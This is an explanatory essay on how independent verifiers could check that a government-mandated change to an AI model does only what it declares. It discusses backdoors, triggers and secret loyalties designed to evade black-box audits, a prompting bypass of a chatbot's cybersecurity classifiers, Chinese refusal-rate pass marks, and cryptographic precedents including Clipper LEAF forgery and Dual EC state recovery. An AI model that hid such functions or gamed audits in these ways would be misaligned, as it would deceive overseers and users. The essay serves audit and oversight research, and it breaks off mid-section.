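# Verifying that a state-mandated change to an AI model does only what it claims

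## What a mandated change is, and what has to be shown about it

A mandated change is an alteration to an AI model, or to the system around it, that a developer makes because a government required it or made it a condition of release. Governments issue such orders with a stated purpose. The developer then announces that it has complied, and the public uses a product that differs from the old one in ways most people cannot see. A verifier is a party independent of both the government and the developer that tries to find out whether the change does what was declared and nothing else.

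Verifying a mandated change is a narrower job than judging whether a model is safe, and it doesn't require deciding whether the order was wise. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) distinguishes assessment, which is open-ended, from verification, which confirms or refutes a stated requirement or claim. For example, finding out what data went into a model is assessment, while testing the claim that a developer trained a particular model on a particular dataset is verification.

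### How a developer changes a model

A chatbot runs on a neural network, which passes information through layers of connected nodes. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights determine how the model responds. Nobody writes them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that an algorithm adjusts them during training when the model makes mistakes. The first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses an enormous collection of text. Later, fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its existing weights.

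Suppose a government orders the developer of a popular chatbot to stop it from compiling the home addresses of private people. The chatbot can search the web, and it has been piecing addresses together from sources such as property records and old club newsletters. To comply, the developer fine-tunes the model on 5,000 examples, each a request paired with the answer the model should give. In most of them, somebody asks where a named private person lives, and the answer is a refusal. The rest are requests that the order does not prohibit, such as for the address of a town hall or a dental practice, and the answer provides the address. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the desired answers more probable. Here, "the original model" means the model before fine-tuning, and "the changed model" means the model after it.

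The change adjusts a great many of the model's numbers, most of them very slightly, rather than adding a line that states the rule about addresses. The model uses the same numbers when it translates a letter or writes a program.

The developer could have complied in other ways. Machine unlearning removes the influence of specific training data from a finished model, according to the glossary of the US standards institute NIST (2025). Here, that data might be the leaked customer lists in the original training text. Unlearning would do little if the chatbot can still look up the address. Adding a sentence to the system prompt, a standing instruction that the system places before whatever the user types, would take less work and could alter the behaviour without changing any weights. The developer could also put a filter around the model to block, reroute or alter requests or answers. The filter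 could be a plain list of names or a classifier, which is a separate model that sorts inputs into classes such as allowed and blocked.

Which of these the developer chose matters a good deal to a verifier. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes changes to the model layer, which is the weights, from changes to the system layer, which includes system prompts, classifiers, web retrieval and the routing that decides how the system handles a request. The paper observes that current governance frameworks focus mainly on the model layer, though many changes are made to the system layer. A verifier who compared two files of weights, even number by number, would not detect a change to a filter.

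### The four claims

When the developer announces that its chatbot no longer compiles private addresses, as ordered, the announcement contains four separate claims:

1. The declared effect is present.
2. There are no serious side effects.
3. There is no covert function.
4. The model that the verifier examined is the model in use.

M₀ is the original model, M₁ is the changed model, and D is the set of requests that the order covers. The declared effect is what the order or the developer says the change does, which is that M₁ declines requests in D. A verifier can test this with a few hundred such requests, in several languages and with the question split into innocent-looking parts, to see how often M₁ declines and where it fails to. The result holds for the conditions of the test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) says that such tests, given enough coverage, can provide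 empirical bounds on compliance within a specified regime. A bound may well be enough for this claim.

A side effect is a change in behaviour that nobody declared or intended. For example, the changed model might refuse to say where the nearest pharmacy is or to lay out an envelope. Outside D, M₁ should answer as M₀ did. A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so a single pair of replies proves little, and the verifier has to compare the distribution of answers from each model. Fine-tuning also shifts weights that other tasks use, so small differences may appear almost anywhere, and someone has to decide how large a difference counts as serious.

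A covert function is a change in behaviour that someone intended and did not declare. It can fall inside or outside D. Suppose the changed model declines every request for a private address unless the request contains a certain odd phrase, in which case it compiles everything it can find. The order has then taken this capability away from everyone except those who know the phrase. A hidden behaviour of this kind is called a backdoor, and the input pattern that activates it is called its trigger.

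Some covert functions have less simple triggers. One example is a secret loyalty, a model's undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) contrasts it with the standard backdoor, which ties a fixed trigger to a fixed behaviour. A secret loyalty can activate under flexible conditions and take forms that nobody settled in advance. The paper defines a narrow secret loyalty in terms a verifier could measure. Outputs that favour the beneficiary become more probable than in the baseline model, and only when an activation condition is present. In the address case, the changed model might treat donors to the ruling party as private people and donors to the opposition as public figures. Each refusal, taken alone, would look like obedience to the order. To learn whether a detection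 method can catch such behaviour, researchers build model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known hidden behaviour.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rank hidden changes by sophistication, from systematic ideological bias through triggered backdoors to loyalties that a model pursues through its own scheming. They regard bias as the easiest to detect because it appears whenever someone asks about the subject, whereas a backdoor can stay inactive throughout an evaluation. They thought models were not yet capable of the most sophisticated kind of loyalty, but might be soon.

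### Why absence is harder to show

The claims about side effects and covert functions are both claims that something is absent, across more inputs than anyone can search. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible messages of exactly 20 words. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but they can't be ruled out, because a trigger can be gibberish too. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, conclude that there are too many possible inputs to understand a system completely from queries alone, so evaluators fall back on guesses about which inputs are relevant.

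Random sampling can help a verifier estimate how common an accidental side effect could be. Suppose the verifier draws 10,000 ordinary requests at random and finds no fault. A fault that affected 3 in 10,000 such requests would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of escaping notice, so the verifier can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. This is useful because an accidental fault that rarely appears usually does limited harm, though a rare but grave one needs a separate search.

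The reasoning fails for covert functions, because whoever plants one chooses the trigger so that it will not turn up in a sample. NIST's definition of a trojan requires that the trigger be rare in normal operation. The designer may also know what the tests are, and Casper and colleagues point out that a developer with information about query-based tests can adjust the model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that results on a finite set of tests do not guarantee that a particular mechanism produced the behaviour. A model that declines 500 requests for addresses may have learned the rule about private people, or only a rule about how such questions begin.

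What the verifier of a mandated change does have, and the auditor of a wholly new model lacks, is a point of comparison. Model diffing means finding out what changed between two models by comparing their outputs, internal activity or weights. It spares the verifier from judging every oddity in M₁, because an oddity that M₀ shares did not come from the change. (It may still be a backdoor, of course, only an older one.)

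The claim that the examined model is the model in use is hard to verify for a different reason, because users reach most commercial chatbots over a network and never hold the weights. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects a model's behaviour but isn't publicly disclosed. They also distinguish the name of a model family, behind which the actual model may change, from an identifier for one fixed version. The examined model may differ from the public one without any intent to deceive. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that a model can change considerably in the weeks before release, so that evaluators end up with a different version from the one the public gets. A provider could also deliberately give the verifier a clean model and everybody else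 a different one.

Two tools from cryptography and computer security can help verify a mandated change. A commitment is a short published value that ties its publisher to a specific file without revealing it, so anyone who later sees the file can check whether it was replaced. An attestation is a signed statement from secure hardware about which program or model it ran.

### Three suspects

How hard the verifier must look depends on who might be hiding something.

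The government may be hiding part of the change from the developer. A government seldom changes the weights itself, but it writes the order and may also supply material for the work, such as a list of protected names, a ready-made classifier, or some of the 5,000 examples. NIST lists control over part of the training data among an attacker's possible capabilities, and that is enough to plant a backdoor in a model that the developer trains in good faith. Banerjee and Aarne remark that most data for this late stage of training comes from private sources, so an attacker ordinarily needs an insider. A mandate could remove that obstacle, because the developer would openly accept the government's data in order to comply. Even if the mandate did not provide this access, a state could still try to recruit an employee. In this case the verifier's best ally is the developer, which holds the records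 and has good reason to share them.

A developer using the order as cover controls far more: the examples, the training code, the weights, the system prompt, the filter, the account of what it did, and the choice of which model the verifier sees. It might declare 5,000 examples and train on 5,200. It can cite the order to explain why the weights changed, and perhaps as a legal ground for declining questions. "The developer" may mean only some people within the company. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as business, but they also mention the junior engineers who handle training data and weights every day. The government may help the verifier against a dishonest developer, and may have the power to compel disclosure.

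When the government and the developer collude, the verifier loses that help. The published order can have an unpublished annex. The records can agree with one another because the same people prepared them, and neither party gains by exposing the other. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade audits by how much the auditor must take on trust, and reserve the highest grade for audits that can rule out material deception by the company. They did not think that grade was technically or organisationally feasible yet. Ruling out collusion is harder still, because the deceiving parties then include the state whose secrecy laws bind the verifier.

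### What a verifier may be allowed to see

| Access to | What the verifier can do | In the address case |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send requests and read the answers | Ask for addresses in many wordings, and ask about everything else |
| Output probabilities | See how probable the model makes each possible next word | Notice that a forbidden answer has become likelier before it ever appears |
| Weights | Run both models, inspect their internal activity, fine-tune copies | Look for the parts of the model that the change altered |
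| Training data | Read and search the examples | Read all 5,000 |
| Training process | Inspect code, settings, logs and saved intermediate versions, or watch the run | Repeat the fine-tuning and compare the results |

The literature labels levels of access by colour. Black-box access means being able only to query a model, while white-box access means being able to inspect its weights and internal activity. The categories in between are less settled. Casper and colleagues count the ability to fine-tune a model as white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses grey-box for a business that has the logs and system prompts of its own deployment but not the weights. Definitions also differ on training data. Brundage and colleagues include it in white-box access, but according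 to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), such access typically leaves it out. A statement that the verifier had "white-box access" therefore does not establish whether anyone read the 5,000 examples, so it is safer to name what the verifier had access to.

An outsider usually starts with queries. These test the system as people use it, but as Casper and colleagues point out, queries alone do not let anyone study the filter separately from the model. If an address request fails, the verifier can't tell which of the two blocked it. Access to output probabilities makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the chance of a particular forbidden answer has risen from one in 10,000 to one in 500. A verifier who could only sample answers would need hundreds or thousands of attempts to notice, but one with the probabilities could find the new figure in a single calculation. Developers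 have reason to be cautious about sharing these probabilities, because they can also help an outsider work out a model's size and design.

Auditors can examine the model itself most thoroughly if they have access to its weights, although some backdoors provably escape detection even then. The developer can give them this access without handing over a copy. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's machines but cannot take the weights away.

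Training data is another kind of evidence, and a fine-tuning run of this size uses little enough of it to read. At a minute each, one person could read the 5,000 examples in about 83 hours. Reading them would not show that the developer used these examples, or only these. The verifier needs evidence about the training process to establish that. With enough of this evidence, the verifier can make a reference model by independently applying the declared change to the original model, then check how far the result differs from what the developer produced. The verifier would still face what Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem, which is confirming that no relevant system or training run has been left out. If the developer will not disclose the data or the weights, a zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace part of the inspection, because it proves that a computation was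 done as stated without revealing the secret inputs.

Time also belongs on the list. Charnock and colleagues treat it as a separate dimension of access, because an evaluator with a week or two can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 working days for most model evaluations. A verifier looking for a covert function, without knowing what it does or what triggers it, would have reason to ask for longer.

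## Orders governments have given, and how far their wording can be tested

An order to stop compiling the home addresses of private people is too vague to test as it stands. It leaves open whether a mayor is a private person, whether one leaked address in a thousand requests is a breach, and whether the chatbot may refuse to give the address of a dentist who works from home. Two honest verifiers could run the same tests and reach opposite verdicts. To prevent this, the order would have to specify which requests it covers, what counts as a refusal, how often the model must refuse those requests, how often it may refuse anything else, and whether these figures apply to the model alone or to the model with its filters.

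A verifier can check a change only against a specification, and whoever drafts it decides much of the outcome in advance, because a behaviour it leaves out can't fail the test. Governments have differed widely in how much they specify. China has published pass marks. The United States restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 without publicly specifying any change to the model, and a US memorandum on buying AI sets out principles but no numbers.

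### China's pass marks

Providers of public AI services in China file with the authorities. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, published in February 2024 by the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), set out the safety assessment they should submit with the filing. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China later issued a national standard based on that document, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025 with the same main thresholds.

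Both texts list 31 risks. Eight fall under "socialist core values" and include inciting the subversion of state power and harming the national image. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

The provider needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week. The library must hold at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political risks and 100 for each form of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the provider decides how to allocate the other 7,500. The provider also builds three banks of test questions and tests the model on a random sample from each.

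| Question bank | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last row is a written limit on side effects, which is rare. A developer ordered to suppress certain political answers can easily comply by making the model refuse anything near the subject. The third bank penalises that. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Many of these topics are close to the forbidden subjects, so one would expect excessive refusals there. The equivalent in the address case would be a bank of questions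 about town halls and dental practices, with a maximum refusal rate.

A model can pass the test even if its true refusal rate is above the 5 per cent limit. Suppose it refuses 15 of 300 permitted questions, exactly the limit. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/300), or about 1.3 percentage points. The Wilson method, which suits low rates better than simply taking two standard errors either side, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 8 per cent. A model with a true refusal rate of 7 per cent would pass about one time in ten, and a model exactly at the limit would fail more than four times in ten. Narrowing the interval to one percentage point either side would take about 1,800 questions. The assessment method also sets no limit on how often a provider may draw a fresh sample after a failure.

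A second weakness is that the refusals can all fall on one topic, and asking more questions would not fix this. The bank needs only 20 questions on each topic, which is 4 per cent of a 500-question bank. A model could therefore refuse every question about Chinese history, answer everything else, and stay within the 5 per cent limit. With the smallest permitted bank and sample, it would pass about 19 times in 20. The same arithmetic applies to the questions a model must refuse, so a model could answer every forbidden question about one of the 17 political and discrimination risks and still pass. A separate limit for each topic would help, but it would need far more questions, since one refusal out of 20 is already 5 per cent.

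The limit also covers only refusals, so it does not count slanted answers to questions about history. The 2025 standard calls for accuracy but defines it partly as agreement with "mainstream perception", and the assessor checks only that the provider has technical measures in place. Somebody has to read the models' answers to find this kind of side effect.

The 2025 standard addresses covert functions by requiring providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find, for example by fine-tuning or machine unlearning. But the assessor looks for a technical plan and records of the inspections. The standard specifies no inspection method or minimum detection rate, so a provider that searched badly and found nothing would comply.

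The 2025 version also makes it less clear how firmly the limit on refusals binds. TC260 had put the pass marks for refusals in the main text and made them mandatory, but that version moves them to an appendix marked "for reference". The main text keeps the 90 per cent mark for safe answers, but on refusals it requires only that the model refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. Read literally, that rule allows no errors, and the 5 per cent tolerance appears only in the appendix.

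Under the 2024 document, the provider may carry out the assessment itself or hire a third party. A provider that does its own assessment may write the questions, choose the sample and grade the answers, but at least three responsible people must sign the report. The developers Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek also helped draft the 2025 standard, together with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. This is a problem for a verifier worried about collusion.

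Because the thresholds and topics are public, an outsider with only query access can write 300 questions about Chinese geography, customs and health and count the refusals. The 90 per cent threshold is harder to check because it applies to the model's direct output, before any other processing, and an outsider sees only what the filters let through.

### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, for general use, had classifiers that block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards through prompting. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

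After learning of Amazon's report, the government issued an export-control directive on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the directive barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone. A senior administration official attributed the Commerce Department's controls to the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the release, as Lawrence reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

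The directive restricted who could use the models but did not order any change to them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a change made as part of resolving the restrictions. Anthropic trained a new classifier, in close contact with the government, to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026), and Fable 5 was back the next day. Anthropic did not say whether the government had made the classifier a formal condition.

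To check this change, a verifier would therefore have to take the specification from the developer's announcement. Anthropic stated that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Testing this figure could be quick. If a verifier made 300 independent attempts and the classifier blocked them all, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate was below 1 per cent. But the verifier would need Amazon's report and a rule for deciding when a reworded prompt still uses the same technique. Anthropic did not say how many attempts its figure was based on or how it had varied them.

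"Blocked" also needs a definition. When the classifier stops a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration of an exploit, and used this to argue that the technique had exposed nothing unique to its strongest model. So a user whose request never reached Fable 5 might get the answer anyway. The block would then have succeeded if the government wanted to stop Fable 5 from answering, but failed if it wanted to keep the answer from the user. It is unclear from the published accounts which it wanted.

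For side effects there is no number at all. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. The figures it has given at other times do not fill the gap:

- At launch, fallbacks to the older model occurred in under 5 per cent of sessions, according to the company's figure in Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. This predates the new classifier, and it mixes justified blocks with mistaken ones across cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
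- In August, an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). That concerns a different set of safeguards.
- With the next version, users of the programming tool Claude Code could expect about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of the drop came from a decision to allow searches for vulnerabilities.

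A 60 per cent cut could mean a fall from ten interventions per hundred sessions to four, or from one to 0.4. Without the starting level, nobody can calculate how much the June change had added.

A verifier also could not rely on examples of harmless requests that the system blocked in July, because SC Media had reported similar complaints at launch, before the directive. One security researcher had found that even asking the model to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. To attribute such a block to the mandated change, the verifier would need results from the original system, which the public could use only from 9 to 12 June.

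After the models returned, Anthropic published a detailed account of what its classifiers should and should not block. It sorts requests into four categories, from prohibited (such as ransomware) to benign (such as debugging and secure coding). The company describes any blocks in the benign category as likely false positives. In a middle category of low-risk requests that could serve attack or defence, it expects to allow many but still block "a large fraction". A verifier could use these lists to build two question banks, much like the Chinese ones, but would have no pass mark for the results. Anthropic also warned that the classifiers might change over time.

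Users can at least see and count these blocks. Other safeguards in Fable 5 were invisible at first, and on 11 June Willison (2026) recorded Anthropic's apology for that choice and its promise to make them visible. The company had reasoned that visible safeguards take longer to get right because people can probe them, but a verifier would want to probe them too.

An outside body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". That phrase includes no error rate and does not cover benign requests. The trade press did not check the verdict independently. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* attributes it to Anthropic. CAISI's independence is also open to question because it belongs to the Commerce Department,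 which imposed the controls and then lifted them.

### The American disclosure rule

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in the models' outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

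In Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), White House budget director Russell Vought tells agencies how to put the order into contracts. The memorandum sets no pass mark for its principles. A verifier could try pairs of prompts that differ only in the political side they concern, and compare the answers. The memorandum mentions this method, but as something the vendor does and reports, and it does not specify how large a difference would be a violation. The ban on intentional encoding is even harder to test, because a skewed answer can come from a deliberate choice or from an accident of the training data, and a verifier cannot tell which from the answer alone.

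Vought's memorandum also lets agencies ask vendors for what amounts to a list of mandated changes. Every agency must request basic documents from a vendor, such as the acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores. An agency that wants more assurance may ask what the vendor has modified or configured to comply with a regulation of any government other than the US federal government, including US states and foreign countries.

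The item on other governments' regulations leaves out changes made for the federal government itself. In 2026, Anthropic made one change of each kind. To comply with a European Union code of practice, it added a watermark to the text its newer models produce, which lets a detection tool estimate whether the model was involved in writing it. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic states that the watermark has no practical impact on the quality or content of the outputs. An agency that asks about other governments' regulations should be told about the watermark, but Anthropic does not have to disclose under that item the classifier it trained while negotiating with Washington. Another optional item, on the types of output that filters restrict, might reveal the classifier, but not the government's part in it.

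The exclusion also covers changes that result from the memorandum. If an agency finds that a model violates the two principles, it can demand corrective action and end the contract if the vendor refuses. A vendor that retrains its model in response has changed it at a government's request, but the item on other governments does not require the vendor to tell the next agency. The word "regulation" may narrow the item further, since a government can also obtain a change through a private request or a threat to withhold approval.

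Even a full answer would go to the agency as a customer. The memorandum does not require publication, exempts national security systems, and lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it. Vought also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data "such as specific model weights". There are good commercial and security reasons for that advice, but an agency that follows it would normally learn of a change from the vendor's description and be unable to compare the internals of the original and changed models.

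Agencies can ask for more in their own contracts. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a clause that omits the item on other governments but requires advance written notice of material changes to a model's architecture, training data sources, safety policies or content moderation if they are reasonably likely to affect the factuality, neutrality or safety of its outputs. The clause also defines neutrality by default behaviour, which a verifier can observe, and provides for bias tests on question sets that the government defines or approves. The vendor must give notice no matter who asked for the change, including the federal government. But the notice goes to the government and does not have to identify who asked.

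## What cryptographers found when they checked government-supplied components

Even when an order is precise, somebody has to check what the developer delivered. Cryptographers have had this problem since the 1970s, because the US National Security Agency (NSA) has helped design encryption that the public uses. The NSA protects government communications and also intercepts other people's, so it has reason both to strengthen a public cipher and to weaken it. In three cases, outsiders tried to find out which it had done, and enough information has since become public to judge how well they did.

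### The unexplained tables in DES

In 1973 and 1974 the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, asked for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. IBM submitted one, the bureau consulted the NSA about it, and in 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Outsiders worried because the key had shrunk from 128 bits in Lucifer, the IBM cipher on which DES was based, to 56, and because some internal tables had changed without explanation.

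DES encrypts 64 bits at a time, in 16 rounds. In each round it mixes half of the block with part of the key and feeds the result through eight substitution tables, each of which takes six bits and returns four. The tables are the only part of the cipher that isn't linear. If they were linear, an attacker could find the key by solving linear equations, so the tables were an obvious place to hide a weakness.

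Outsiders could see every entry in the tables but not the reasons for them. In September 1976 the bureau held a workshop on the mathematics of DES, and Branstad, Gait and Katzke wrote up the workshop. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), the experts judged the cipher sound, but some complained that they could not assess it fully because IBM would not share all its design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA had asked it not to discuss sensitive information that the agency's tests had turned up.

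The Senate committee's staff interviewed people at the NSA and IBM and concluded that the NSA "did not tamper with the design". They also found that the agency had "indirectly assisted" with the tables and convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. The full study was classified, so the public had to trust the committee's conclusions.

Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained the tables in 1994 in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. His team had chosen them to resist differential cryptanalysis, an attack that IBM knew by 1974 and that academics published only around 1990. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES mixes the same key bits into both messages of a pair, so those bits cancel out of the difference between them, and the attacker can follow the difference from round to round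 without knowing the key. The tables make the difference harder to follow, but if a given input difference often produces the same output difference, the attacker can guess the path and work back to the key.

IBM therefore required that changing one input bit of a table always change at least two output bits. It also required that, for any input difference, no more than 8 of the 32 input pairs with that difference give the same output difference. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept these rules secret, because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers.

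The tables did this job well. By Coppersmith's figures, the attacker's best path survives two rounds with a probability of 35/8,192, or about 1 in 234. The attack has to follow that path through 12 rounds, or six such steps, so the path survives about once in 234⁶, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴, tries. That matches the number of chosen messages that the academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir estimated they would need, far more than anyone could expect a target to encrypt.

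Coppersmith was not a neutral witness, but much of his account has support beyond his word. Each table has only 64 possible inputs, so anyone can check it against most of the rules, and Biham and Shamir had no part in the design. It is less clear who deserves the credit. Coppersmith gives it to IBM and mentions only "technical advice" from the NSA, while Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, credits the NSA with suggesting improvements to the tables. Felten's assessment is one of seven that NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (2014) published in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*.

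The change that did weaken DES, the reduction of its key to 56 bits, was public. A key of that length has about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible values, and at another workshop in 1976 one scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try them all within a day. Felten knew of no technical justification for the reduction, though Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another of the seven, noted that it made the cipher easier to build into the hardware of the time. Critics could argue about the key length using ordinary arithmetic, but they could not resolve their suspicion of the tables for 17 years. The secrecy around the tables turned out to have protected a strength in the design.

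### Skipjack and the Clipper chip

The government had published the DES algorithm and withheld only the reasons for its design, but it withheld both for Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA designed. Skipjack was part of the Clipper chip, which the government announced in April 1993 for encrypting telephone calls.

The chip gave the government a declared way to decrypt calls. At the start of each call, it sent a law enforcement access field, or LEAF, containing an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Two agencies each held half of the number needed to decrypt the copy, and would release their halves for an authorised wiretap. Critics asked why anyone should trust the secret cipher, which might also contain an undeclared way to decrypt calls.

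*SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes how five outside experts, invited by NIST, examined Skipjack's classified design. Skipjack's designer explained the complete algorithm and the reason for each feature, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team presented its results. The reviewers first met on 21 June and issued their report on 28 July. They tested whether Skipjack's output looked random, looked for weak keys, and examined whether its structure was vulnerable to differential cryptanalysis. They ran the statistical tests on a computer at the NSA, with programming help from NSA staff. One reviewer, David Maher, was then working on the AT&T telephone device that would use the chip.

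They reached three conclusions:

- Trying every key would not be practical for 30 to 40 years. Skipjack's 80-bit key is 24 bits longer than that of DES, and if the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for breaking Skipjack to become as cheap as breaking DES was in 1993.
- There was "no significant risk" of a shortcut that avoided trying every key.
- The cipher's strength did not depend on keeping the algorithm secret.

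The second conclusion had the weakest support. The reviewers acknowledged that a full evaluation would take many years of work, so they concentrated on the NSA's own design and evaluation process and added some tests. A dishonest agency might be able to describe a thorough evaluation, just as an honest one would.

The government declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998. A day later, after several hours of analysis, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) reported in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* that they could break a version with 16 of the 32 rounds faster than by trying every key. This did not break the full cipher, so it did not contradict the five reviewers, but it suggested that the safety margin might not be huge. The 1993 report had given the public no figures on that margin. Declassification also let people outside government test variations on the design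 for the first time. Skipjack alternates two kinds of round in groups of eight, and Biham and colleagues found that groups of four would have made the 16-round version much easier to attack.

By then an outsider had found a flaw in another part of the chip. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls discovering it in 1994 as a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. The NSA had given him a sample card containing a related chip with the same access feature. He did not know the classified details, but he effectively had black-box access, since he could send the card data and see what it accepted.

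The 128-bit LEAF held a 32-bit serial number, the encrypted 80-bit key for the call, and a 16-bit checksum, and the chip encrypted all three again together. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid LEAF, which was meant to stop people from leaving it out. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's individual key, so it could verify only the checksum, not whether the encrypted call key was genuine. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so about one in that many made-up LEAFs would pass.

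A user could therefore feed made-up LEAFs to a chip until it accepted one, and then send that one. The receiving chip would accept it too, so the two parties would get Skipjack's full encryption strength while investigators got nothing they could use. NIST responded that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that users could defeat the feature, but only with substantial time and trouble. Blaze considered the search a very low barrier even for 1993.

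The review of the cipher could not have ruled this out. Brickell and colleagues had written that security depended on the whole system, but they left the LEAF and key storage for a later report. Even a perfect Skipjack would not protect callers if somebody copied the stored keys, and it would not help the police if callers forged the LEAF. Buyers also had no easy way to confirm that a chip contained the cipher the experts had reviewed, because the protection against reverse engineering that kept the algorithm secret also prevented buyers from inspecting it. Someone who examines only the weights of a changed AI model is in much the same position as the five reviewers, who had assessed only one part of the system.

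### How Dual EC worked

Dual EC is a method of generating random numbers. Encryption keys come from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the encrypted traffic, however good the cipher is. The NSA contributed the method, and NIST published it in June 2006 as one of four in its standard for random number generation.

The method uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. Adding together s copies of a point P gives sP. A computer can calculate sP quickly even when s is enormous, but on a suitable curve no publicly known algorithm could recover s from P and sP in a feasible time.

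The standard specified two points, P and Q. The generator keeps a secret number s, called its state. If x(…) stands for the first coordinate of a point, each step consists of two calculations:

- Output: x(sQ), with the first 16 bits removed
- Next state: s′ = x(sP)

Someone who sees an output cannot ordinarily work back to the state. But suppose an attacker knows a number d for which P = dQ. The attacker can then proceed as follows:

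1. Try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. About half give the first coordinate of a point on the curve, and one of those points is sQ. (Its mirror image has the same first coordinate and leads to the same result.)
2. Multiply each candidate point by d. For the right candidate, d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.
3. Take the first coordinate of the result, which is the next state, s′.
4. Use s′ to predict the next output, and discard the candidates that predict it wrongly.

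From then on, the attacker can predict every output until the generator takes in fresh randomness. Real products were often harder to attack. According to Project Bullrun's research site *Dual EC DRBG*, the 2006 version was difficult to exploit if the program mixed in additional input for each block of output, even input an attacker could guess. A March 2007 revision removed that obstacle.

### Why the points could not show who knew the secret

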